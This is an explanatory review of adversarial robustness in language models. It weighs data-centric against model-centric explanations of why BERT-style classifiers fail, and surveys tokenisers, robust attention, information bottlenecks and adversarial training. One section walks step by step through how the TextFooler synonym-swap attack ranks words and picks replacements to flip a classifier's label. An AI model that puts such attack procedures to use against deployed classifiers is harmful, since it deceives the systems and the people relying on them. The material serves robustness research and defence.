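# Data-centric and model-centric explanations of adversarial robustness in language models

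## Attacks on text classifiers and the two kinds of explanation

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps answering correctly when someone makes small changes to its input that should not change the correct label. Researchers call these changes perturbations. For a language model, they are typically misspellings or swapped synonyms. When a search procedure finds a perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly, the resulting text is an adversarial example.

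The idea of an adversarial attack comes from image recognition, where two pictures can look identical to a person and still receive different predictions. Text has no exact counterpart, because a reader can see every changed letter or word. Whether a perturbed text keeps its meaning is therefore a matter of judgement, which affects most measurements in this field.

Researchers also disagree about where the weakness comes from. Model-centric explanations attribute it to the model's architecture, tokeniser (the component that cuts text into the units the network reads), loss function (the quantity that training drives down) or training procedure, while data-centric explanations attribute it to properties of the training data. Most of the direct evidence on either side dates from 2019 to 2024 and concerns text classifiers of the generation of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.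 BERT's common base version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than current chat models, but BERT remains a standard test bed. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses the older attack methods on it, and *LBA* (2026) uses a new one.

### How a text classifier learns its task

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Engineers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, they train a network on a very large general corpus. BERT, for example, learns to predict hidden words. The network learns to represent each word and each text as an embedding, a vector of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of the task. These datasets vary widely in size. MR, a collection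 of single-sentence film reviews, has about 9,000 training texts, while the Yelp set of customer reviews has 560,000.

The finished classifier scores every label and predicts the one with the highest score. "Training data" can mean the pre-training corpus or the fine-tuning set. In data-centric studies of BERT, it usually means the fine-tuning set.

### One sentence through TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-swapping attack that many later studies use as a benchmark. The attack is black-box, meaning that it requires no access to the network's parameters or training data. The attacker sees only the predicted label and confidence scores for each text it submits.

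One of their examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target model, a recurrent neural network (an older design than BERT), classified the sentence correctly.

TextFooler begins by ranking the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened sentence, and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

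I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here X is the sentence, Y the correct label, and F_Y(X) the classifier's score for that label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full sentence scores 0.95 for "negative" and the sentence without "contrived" scores 0.65. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.30. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks the word higher. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

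Next it selects up to 50 candidate synonyms for the most important word. These are the word's nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, in a set of embeddings adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

TextFooler then keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compute embeddings of the old and new sentences, and rejects the candidate if the two embeddings are not similar enough.

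TextFooler runs the surviving versions through the classifier. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original, and the attack ends. If none does, it keeps the swap that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if the words run out before the label flips. In the example, three swaps changed the classifier's label to positive: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

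TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words on average and using 166 queries per text. On the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing only 6.1% of the words.

Perturbations chosen for their effect on a classifier do much more damage than accidental ones, such as typos in an email. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words as in their full attack but picked the positions at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, it kept 80.8%, compared with 12.5% under the full attack. The weakened version still searched for the most damaging synonym at each position, so synonyms chosen at random would presumably do even less harm.

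For a second comparison, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, made eight copies of each AG News text, replaced 40% of the content words in each copy with random words of similar meaning, and added up BERT's scores over the copies. With no special training for this, BERT classified 87.9% of the texts correctly, compared with 94.6% without the rewording. The same procedure also corrected most of the errors that TextFooler had caused. A wording that causes an error therefore often has close alternatives that do not. Robustness to random noise describes a model's average behaviour over many possible changes, while adversarial robustness describes its behaviour under the worst change that a search can find, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

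### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Studies report the outcome of an attack in two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so higher means more robust. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified test texts that the attack turns into errors, so lower means more robust. Texts that the model got wrong from the start lower the first figure and do not enter the second. One converts into the other as follows:

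ASR = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

*Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2023), a study of robust training examples, reports that a BERT classifier for SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, has an accuracy of 92.1% on clean text and 6.1% under TextFooler. The ASR is therefore (92.1 − 6.1) / 92.1 = 93.4%.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate (ASR) can rank models differently. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler reduced the accuracy of two BERT classifiers to 26.0%, one from 78.0% and the other from 77.0%. Their ASRs are 66.7% and 66.2%, so the model with the lower clean accuracy has the better (lower) ASR. The gap is trivial here, but it grows when a defence greatly reduces clean accuracy, and a careful comparison then needs both figures.

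Both figures also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) includes experiments on a retriever, a model that finds texts relevant to a query. Adversarial training, or training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss, seemed to cut the ASR sharply when the search ran for at most 128 steps. The benefit looked much smaller when the search ran for up to 512 steps and tried more variants at each step.

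### Whether adversarial texts keep their meaning

An ASR of 93% is evidence of fragility only if the original labels are still correct for the perturbed texts. Jin and colleagues checked this with human judges, who gave 92% of a sample of perturbed MR sentences the same label as the originals and scored the similarity of the pairs at 0.91 out of 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that the word "similar" makes the question too easy, since two long texts that differ by a few words look similar whatever those words are. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. One of them changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier could reasonably label as a negative review.

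They then tightened the attack until human judges on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning survived. This took a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, plus a grammar checker. The success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Dataset | Task | ASR, original TextFooler | ASR, tightened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% |
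| Yelp | sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the tightened attack succeeded on 52.9% of MR texts. Jin and colleagues give the threshold's original value as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues give 0.5, so results under the name TextFooler may not all come from quite the same attack.

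Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge individual swaps and reached a harsher verdict. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps, shown in context, scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving meaning. A successful attack usually needs several swaps, and the researchers counted it as valid only if every swap was valid. If swaps are independent, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, about 6% with two and 1.4% with three. Weighting these chances by the number of swaps in real attacks gives an estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid. Across four attack methods, the researchers estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They argue that assuming independence makes the estimate generous to the attacks, though rejecting a whole text for one poor swap makes it stricter.

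The largest human study gives more favorable results for TextFooler and worse ones for some of its rivals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) asked 378 participants to label the sentiment of original texts and of adversarial texts from nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the adversarial ones. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, which does not differ significantly from the originals. For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to propose replacement words, it was 55.4%, barely above chance.

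These findings conflict less than they appear to, because an edit can alter a text's meaning without changing its correct label, and the ASR depends only on the label. Judged by the label, most of TextFooler's successes on short sentiment texts are real errors by the classifier, although few preserve the meaning fully enough to be clean tests. On other tasks, a small change in meaning can more easily change the label. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing "kid" with "girl" hardly disturbs a sentence, yet it changes the right answer when the task is to decide whether that sentence follows from another one about a kid.

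Adversarial texts written by hand also often fail to keep their intended meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), other readers saw the intended sentiment in only 58% of the human-written texts that fooled the classifier. Newer attacks can have the same problem. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges found that 7% of the attack's texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of these texts targeted a classifier that had already been adversarially trained, which may have forced the attack to make cruder changes.

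In fact-checking, *AtomEval* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the rewritten claim still asserted the same thing as the original. With this criterion, success rates fell well below the raw ASR for most types of attack, and the apparent advantage of the most aggressive ones shrank. Human checks remain small. The one in *LBA* used ten volunteers and 50 texts per dataset for each attack.

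### What each kind of explanation holds fixed

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, who predict robustness from 13 features of a training set, offer a notation that makes the dispute easier to state. They write robustness as R(f, D, D*), where f is the model, D the training data and D* a separate test set from the same distribution as D:

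R(f, D, D*) = (1/|D*|) × Σ d(f_D(x), f_D(x + δ)), summed over all texts x in D*

The symbol f_D stands for the model after fine-tuning on D, δ for the perturbation that the attack finds, and d for a measure of the damage. If d is 1 when the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one and 0 otherwise, R is the share of all test texts where this happens, which is 86.0% in the SST-2 example above. Dividing by the number of correctly classified texts instead gives the ASR, the measure Dang and colleagues use. With either measure, a higher value means a less robust model. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* defines R as 1 minus the ASR, so a higher R in that paper means a more robust model.

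A model-centric study holds D and D* fixed and varies f. It might replace the attention layers or add noise to the embeddings, fine-tune each version on the same data, and attack them all. A data-centric study holds f fixed and varies D. Dang and colleagues call the two approaches "model-first" and "data-first", and object that the model-first approach assumes "the model itself, such as its architecture or loss function formulation, is mainly responsible". Zheng and colleagues similarly object that most research on defences looks for better architectures or training methods, although the data has "a decisive impact on the trained model".

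The objection is fair, but it applies to both kinds of explanation. An architecture may resist attacks on one dataset only because of that dataset, and a property of the data that correlates with robustness in BERT may matter only for BERT. A study that varies only one argument of R cannot rule out these possibilities.

The notation also hides some complications. The pre-training corpus is part of f, so holding "the model" fixed can also hold most of the training data fixed. When researchers swap one task's data for another's, D* changes along with D, and the new test texts may be easier to attack. The attack appears only as δ. If synonym swaps make the original label wrong more often in some datasets than in others, a data-centric study can mistake a flaw in the attack for an effect of the training data. This is a practical concern because people's ratings of how well TextFooler preserved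 meaning ranged from 3.05 on Yelp to 3.41 on IMDB in the study by Morris and colleagues.

### Three tests of an explanation

Given these difficulties, it helps to judge both kinds of explanation by the same standard. A good explanation should predict robustness in new cases. Changing the cause it proposes should change robustness, and that result should hold for other models and datasets.

Predicting results on new data helps rule out patterns that fit only the cases that suggested them. For example, if short training texts make a model fragile, researchers should be able to use the length of the texts in an unfamiliar dataset to forecast the attack success rate (ASR) before running any attack. A successful forecast does not establish the cause, because text length may correlate with the number of labels, the topic or the quality of the labelling.

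Intervening on the training data addresses that gap. Hauser and colleagues added randomly reworded copies of the training texts during fine-tuning, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. They concluded that adversarial examples depend closely on the fine-tuning data. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it changes the training procedure as well as the texts, and the model also processes more text in every training step. Adversarial training is similarly hard to classify. It counts as model-centric under the definitions used here because it is a training procedure, even though it works by changing the model's training inputs.

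A result can fail to replicate even on the original model, let alone carry over to a new one. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's adversarial examples to BERT's training set and reported that accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same method with BERT on MR, averaged their results over five training runs, and found no significant change in robustness.

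Individual adversarial texts can also be tested on other models, which gives a rough first hint about shared causes. Jin and colleagues took texts that had fooled BERT and gave them to two older networks trained on the same data. On IMDB, the older networks still classified 84% to 85% of them correctly, so most of those errors were peculiar to BERT. On SNLI, they classified only 55% to 58% correctly. Shared errors fit a data-centric explanation, but they would also appear if the attack had changed the correct answer, because every competent model should then give a new label, which would be counted as an error.

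## Architecture and tokenisation as the source of vulnerability

One model-centric explanation is that language models are fragile because of how they are built. Researchers have tested this by changing the tokeniser, the attention layers that combine information from different tokens, and the final representation from which the output layer computes its scores.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

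BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. It splits off the longest entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the remainder. A common word such as "nature" is a single entry. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of the misspelling "natuee", which WordPiece splits into the three tokens "nat", "##ue" and "##e". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Each piece has its own embedding, so the network no longer uses the embedding it learned for "nature", and every later word moves two positions along.

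The damage from a typo depends on where it falls in a word and on which word contains it. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), WordPiece splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", and the misspelling "robustnesss" only adds a third piece, "##s". The same study used the model's gradients to find the words with the most and the least influence on its output. One typo in the most influential word of each text cut BERT's accuracy on SST film-review sentences from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in a random word cut it to 86.1% and one in the least influential word to 91.7%. Breaking a word's tokenisation therefore causes a misclassification only if the classifier relies on that word, and it learns from its training data which words to rely on.

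*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how much different kinds of noise change the token sequence in five families of tokenisers. Replacing a given share of characters changed the sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting the same share of words. Part of this gap arises because a sentence has more characters than words, so the same share means more edits. The gap per edit is smaller. At a 10% rate, one replaced character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for one deleted word.

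They then tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, on STS-B, which checks whether the similarity of two vectors agrees with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. Every model kept 87% to 89% of its clean score when 10% of the words were deleted, but between 51% and 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced, so the choice of model mattered much more for character replacement.

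The tokeniser explains a good part of that variation. Tao and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation across models divided by their mean. For character noise, it was 14.2% across all nine models, but only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups of models that each shared a tokeniser. Models that share a tokeniser are often similar in other ways too, so a second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers kept the share of damaged characters constant but concentrated the damage in longer runs, which breaks fewer tokens. As the runs grew from 1 to 12 characters, the disturbance per token fell by half and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

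The same contrast appeared, more weakly, in 18 large language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The size of the shift noise caused in their next-token predictions varied by 2.0% for deleted words and 4.8% for replaced characters.

However, the number of tokens an edit changes does not fully explain its effect. When a word edit and a character edit changed the token sequence equally, the word edit moved the sentence's embedding about three times as far. Broken tokens also cannot explain most of TextFooler's success, because its synonyms are correctly spelled. In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, synonym substitution produced a variation between models of only 3.3%, close to the 2.2% for word deletion. The tokeniser may therefore contribute to weakness to typos, but it is much less likely to cause weakness to synonyms.

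### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that takes in single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) should suffer less from typos, because a wrong letter changes only one unit of its input. Tao and colleagues tested this by giving CANINE, which uses one token per character, the same further training as three subword models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its STS-B score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words deleted, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage thus appeared only when characters were altered, as the tokeniser explanation predicts. However, the models also differed in their pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

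Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *TokSuite* by pre-training 14 language models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokeniser. The models had the same architecture, mixture of training data and number of training steps, and any token that two models shared had the same starting embedding. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, such as what the capital of France is, and on versions that native speakers had written with typos, missing accents, unusual keyboards and similar everyday variations. The relative drop is the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses on these perturbed questions, so a lower drop means a more robust model.

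| Tokeniser | Clean accuracy | Relative drop, all perturbations | Relative drop, English spelling and grammar errors | Relative drop, English noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 80% | 22% | 4% | 14% |
| XGLM | 86% | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 84% | 25% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 26% | 11% | 15% |
| Tekken | 85% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| Average of all 14 | 84% | 24% | 11% | 15% |

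The byte-level model had the smallest drop for English spelling and grammar errors, but it was close to average for English noise, the category that includes typos and scanning errors. TokenMonster, a subword tokeniser with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries learned from English alone, had the smallest drop overall. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster did well because it tends to give the same word the same tokens, whereas many tokenisers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a preceding space. If so, consistency may matter more than token size.

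The ranking also depends on the measure, as it does with attack success rate and accuracy under attack. TokenMonster and ByT5 have the lowest clean accuracies of the 14. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share retained under perturbation gives about 63% for TokenMonster, 62% for ByT5 and 64% for the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. These figures are rough because the two averages cover different mixtures of questions, but they suggest that the models that retain the largest share of their accuracy do not answer more perturbed questions correctly.

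Broken tokens did not cause all the errors in the experiment. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week misled 6 of the 14 models, even though each word is a single token.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design influences this kind of robustness more than model size, training duration or data. The evidence on size is fairly direct. With one tokeniser, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. Much larger commercial-scale models, trained for far longer, did only modestly better. The evidence on data is weaker, because all 14 models were trained on the same mixture of texts. The tokenisers also differed in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, algorithm and how they clean up text.

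A tokeniser is partly a product of data, because its vocabulary comes from counting which strings are frequent in a corpus. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well have a single token for it, while one built from edited text probably will not.

*CharacterBERT* (2020) compared BERT with a variant that builds each word's vector from its characters, using MEDNLI, a task of deciding whether one medical statement follows from another. The variant led by less than 1 point of F1, an accuracy-like score, on clean text and by about 5 points when 40% of the test tokens were misspelled. When the training texts also contained misspellings, both models became more robust and the variant still led.

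Tao and colleagues likewise trained BERT twice with the same loss, once with misspelled copies in half of the matching sentence pairs. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT kept 59% of its clean score when trained with the misspelled copies, up from 52% without them. CANINE kept 70%, but BERT improved with its tokeniser unchanged. Both the tokeniser and the training texts therefore seem to contribute to this weakness.

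Engineers cannot simply swap the tokeniser in a pre-trained model. *Noisy Text Data* replaced WordPiece during fine-tuning and testing with a tokeniser that splits only at spaces, and separately with one that cuts words into strings of up to six characters. Both worsened BERT's results on misspelled text. BERT had learned embeddings for WordPiece's entries, so most of the new units had none. A fair test of a tokeniser therefore requires new pre-training, which helps explain why there are so few such tests.

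However, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still tend to fall short of subword models in training efficiency and task performance. Newer designs narrow this gap by grouping bytes into larger patches inside the network. *Bolmo* (2025) describes this grouping as a tokenisation step within the model, and argues that even plain byte models have a tokeniser, namely UTF-8, the standard that encodes text as bytes. If the patch boundaries depend on the content, a typo could in principle shift them again.

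None of these tokeniser comparisons used an attack that searches for the most harmful typo, so they do not establish how much more robust a character-level model is against a determined attacker.

### Attention and outlying tokens

After tokenisation, a transformer (the type of network to which BERT and current chat models belong) passes the tokens through layers of attention. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

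h_i = Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j / √D) v_j

Here D is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The product q_i · k_j is large when the query of token i points in the same direction as the key of token j. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

The exponential in the softmax lets a single token dominate the weighted average. Suppose ten tokens each have a score of 1 for some query, which gives each a weight of 0.1. If an attacker replaces one of them with a token that scores 5, the new token's weight is about 0.86, and the output is close to its value vector. Attention works by concentrating on relevant tokens, so this is a weakness only when an irrelevant or corrupted token gets the high score.

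Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, approach the problem through classical statistics. If all keys have the same length, the attention formula is equivalent to this estimator:

h_i = Σ_j v_j K(q_i − k_j) / Σ_j K(q_i − k_j)

K is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that is large when a key is near the query and small when the key is far away. The denominator is, up to a constant, a kernel density estimate of how densely the keys cluster around the query, and it weights every key equally. Minimising a sum of squared errors produces the same estimate, and squaring gives points far from the rest a disproportionate influence.

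The remedy is to replace the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly with distance. With the Huber loss, a token whose distance x from the estimate is below a threshold a keeps a weight of 1, and a token farther away gets a weight of a/x. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1, then multiply the kernel terms in the numerator and denominator of the formula. Because the weights and the estimate depend on each other, an exact solution needs repeated updates, but Han and colleagues found that a single update was precise enough.

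Their second method, median-of-means, draws several random subsets of the tokens, computes the average kernel value in each, and uses only the subset whose average is the median. A few extreme tokens can distort some subsets without determining the result. A proof for a related version assumes that the subsets do not overlap and that there are more than twice as many subsets as outliers. The experiments used overlapping subsets, each 80% as long as the text, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

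Han and colleagues trained small language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They then replaced selected keywords in the evaluation text with the string "AAA".

| Attention | Perplexity, clean text | Perplexity, keywords replaced | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.29 | 74.56 | 2.17 times |
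| Huber weights | 32.29 | 55.68 | 1.72 times |
| Median-of-means | 34.68 | 52.14 | 1.50 times |

The gain is substantial, and neither method adds parameters. Median-of-means performs slightly worse on clean text because it ignores part of each sequence. But "AAA" is an unusually favourable test for a method that suppresses outliers, because it resembles no ordinary word. It also removes information, which would hinder a human reader too. TextFooler's synonyms have embeddings close to those of the original words, so they may never count as outliers. The study also measured perplexity rather than classification errors, and its only text corpus was WikiText-103, since its other experiments used images and time series. The result supports the claim that standard attention handles conspicuous foreign tokens badly, but provides little evidence about attacks that preserve meaning.

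### A bottleneck in the representation

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, left the tokeniser and the attention layers alone. They inserted an extra layer between BERT's output and the classifier. The idea is that BERT's output contains much more about the text than the classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus. The new layer produces a compressed representation T, trained to minimise:

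L = −I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T)

X is the input text and Y is its label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards T for containing information about the label, and the second penalises it for containing information about the text. The coefficient β sets the balance between them. If β is too small, surplus information about the text passes through the layer, and if it is too large, the layer also discards information the classifier needs.

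Neither term is easy to compute for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues minimise a substitute:

L = L_CE + β · D_KL[P(T|X) ‖ Q(T)]

L_CE is the usual classification loss. For each text, the layer produces a probability distribution P(T|X) rather than a fixed vector, and D_KL measures how far that distribution is from a Gaussian reference distribution Q(T). If every text produced Q(T), T would contain no information about the text. The penalty therefore favours removing information from T, while the classification loss favours keeping the information needed to predict the label.

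The researchers fine-tuned BERT with and without the layer and tested both versions against four attacks, each limited to changing at most 15% of the words. Besides TextFooler, they used BERT-Attack, which takes replacement words from BERT; DeepWordBug, which edits characters; and TextBugger, which replaces words and edits characters. The table lists accuracy without the layer, then with it.

| Dataset | Clean text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
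|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2% → 93.3% | 25.3% → 37.6% | 20.7% → 32.9% | 35.3% → 46.5% | 39.2% → 48.4% |
| AG News | 94.5% → 94.2% | 9.1% → 68.6% | 13.3% → 60.7% | 42.2% → 70.8% | 25.3% → 70.0% |
| IMDB | 91.5% → 91.5% | 0.8% → 52.2% | 0.1% → 38.7% | 5.7% → 58.7% | 24.3% → 64.3% |

Robustness improved with almost no change in clean accuracy. The attacks also required more queries. On IMDB, TextFooler needed 2,078 per text instead of 611.

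Both versions of BERT use WordPiece, so they split misspelled words into the same pieces. Yet accuracy on AG News under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 25.3% in one version to 70.0% in the other. Broken tokens may start the error, but much of the harm evidently depends on how the later layers process them.

With β at 0, the bottleneck becomes an ordinary linear layer. As Zhang and colleagues increased β from 0, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose, then fell when compression became too strong. This suggests that the gain comes from the compression rather than from the added layer alone. That makes the method hard to classify, because the compression comes from a term in the loss function as much as from the network's design.

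Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence that the layer keeps the right information. They scored how much the words that people had marked as carrying a sentence's sentiment contributed to correct predictions. On adversarial sentences from SST-2, this score was higher with the layer. However, they acknowledge that the score rises whenever a model classifies more sentences correctly, so it adds little evidence beyond the accuracy figures.

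### From a successful repair to a cause

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) notes that a spell-checker can easily detect character-level attacks. Correcting the typos before they reach BERT would improve the results, but BERT would be as sensitive to typos as before. XGLM's tokeniser similarly converts decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, to plain letters, so the perturbation largely disappears before the network receives the text. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested 14 models on questions containing such characters, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but the one with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 11%.

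The gain from a repair can also vary with the dataset. The bottleneck layer raised accuracy under TextFooler by 59.5 points on AG News and 51.4 on IMDB, but only 12.3 on SST-2. The 15% limit on swaps does not fully explain the small gain on SST-2. The limit allows very few swaps in a short sentence, so the unprotected model has less accuracy to lose, but when Zhang and colleagues removed it, the layer still raised accuracy only from 5.6% to 21.1%, a gain of 15.5 points. The datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which property is responsible.

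Comparisons between whole architectures are even less stable. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on a range of language tasks with eight kinds of perturbation. It found GPT-2 the most robust overall, but the ranking changed with the task. With characters altered at a rate of 10%, GPT-2 kept 97% of its clean accuracy at recognising paraphrases, compared with 65% for T5 and 43% for BERT. The order reversed on STS-B, where BERT kept 58% of its score, T5 57% and GPT-2 52%. On SST-2, all three kept 84% to 86%.

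GPT-2 also had lower clean scores than BERT on every classification task that Neerudu and colleagues report. A relative measure can make such a model look more robust than it is, because a classifier that has learned little from the words loses little when they change. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 also differ in tokeniser and pre-training data, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT already fine-tuned. The differences between the models therefore cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

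Tao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of eight pre-trained models with different designs, including BERT, ALBERT, XLNet and the encoder of T5. They measured how quickly the STS-B score decayed as they deleted more words. The decay rates initially ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Tao and colleagues then trained all eight models further on the same 50,000 sentence pairs, with a contrastive loss that rewards similar vectors for matching sentences and different vectors for the rest. The rates then ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, so most of the apparent difference between architectures under word deletion disappeared once the models shared this stage of training. The differences under character noise also shrank but remained clear, as the tokeniser explanation would predict.

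Zhang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse, and they designed the bottleneck layer to filter these out. On their account, BERT's weakness originates in the data, and the architecture determines how many of the fragile patterns reach the classifier. Their experiments fit this explanation, but they would also fit a purely model-centric one, because the versions with and without the layer learned from the same texts. To separate the two, researchers would have to remove the suspected patterns from the training data and check whether the unmodified BERT became robust and the layer lost its advantage.

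## Loss functions and training procedures as the source of robustness

Much of the bottleneck layer's effect came from a term added to the loss function. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and alter only the loss or the training procedure, which tests more directly whether BERT is fragile because of how engineers train it.

### The adversarial loss and one step on word embeddings

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training texts:

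min_θ E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

E stands for the average over all training texts x and their labels y. The loss ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, so a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a score of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69. This objective depends only on the training texts themselves, and a model can minimise it while failing on close variants of them. Adversarial training adds a search for the worst variant:

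min_θ E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low under that perturbation.

With real words, the inner search is slow. A sentence of ten words with five possible synonyms each has 6^10 versions, or about 60 million. Many methods therefore perturb the word embeddings, where the gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each coordinate changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image recognition, takes a few small steps along this gradient. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compute each step as follows:

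g = ∇_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

δ ← Π_ε(δ + μg)

Here g is the gradient, μ is the step size, and Π_ε is a projection that shortens δ if it is longer than ε. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses only the sign of each coordinate of g, so every coordinate of δ moves by the same amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word has the embedding (0.40, −0.20), that δ starts at zero and that g is (3, 4). A step size of 0.01 gives δ = (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05. If ε is 0.03, the projection multiplies δ by 0.6 to give (0.018, 0.024). The perturbed embedding is (0.418, −0.176), and the loss rises by about 3 × 0.018 + 4 × 0.024 = 0.15. After a few such steps, the training program updates the model's parameters to lower the loss on both the original and the perturbed input.

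The point (0.418, −0.176) is almost certainly not the embedding of any word, so training of this kind protects the model against inputs that no text can produce. Only an experiment can show whether the protection extends to real synonyms.

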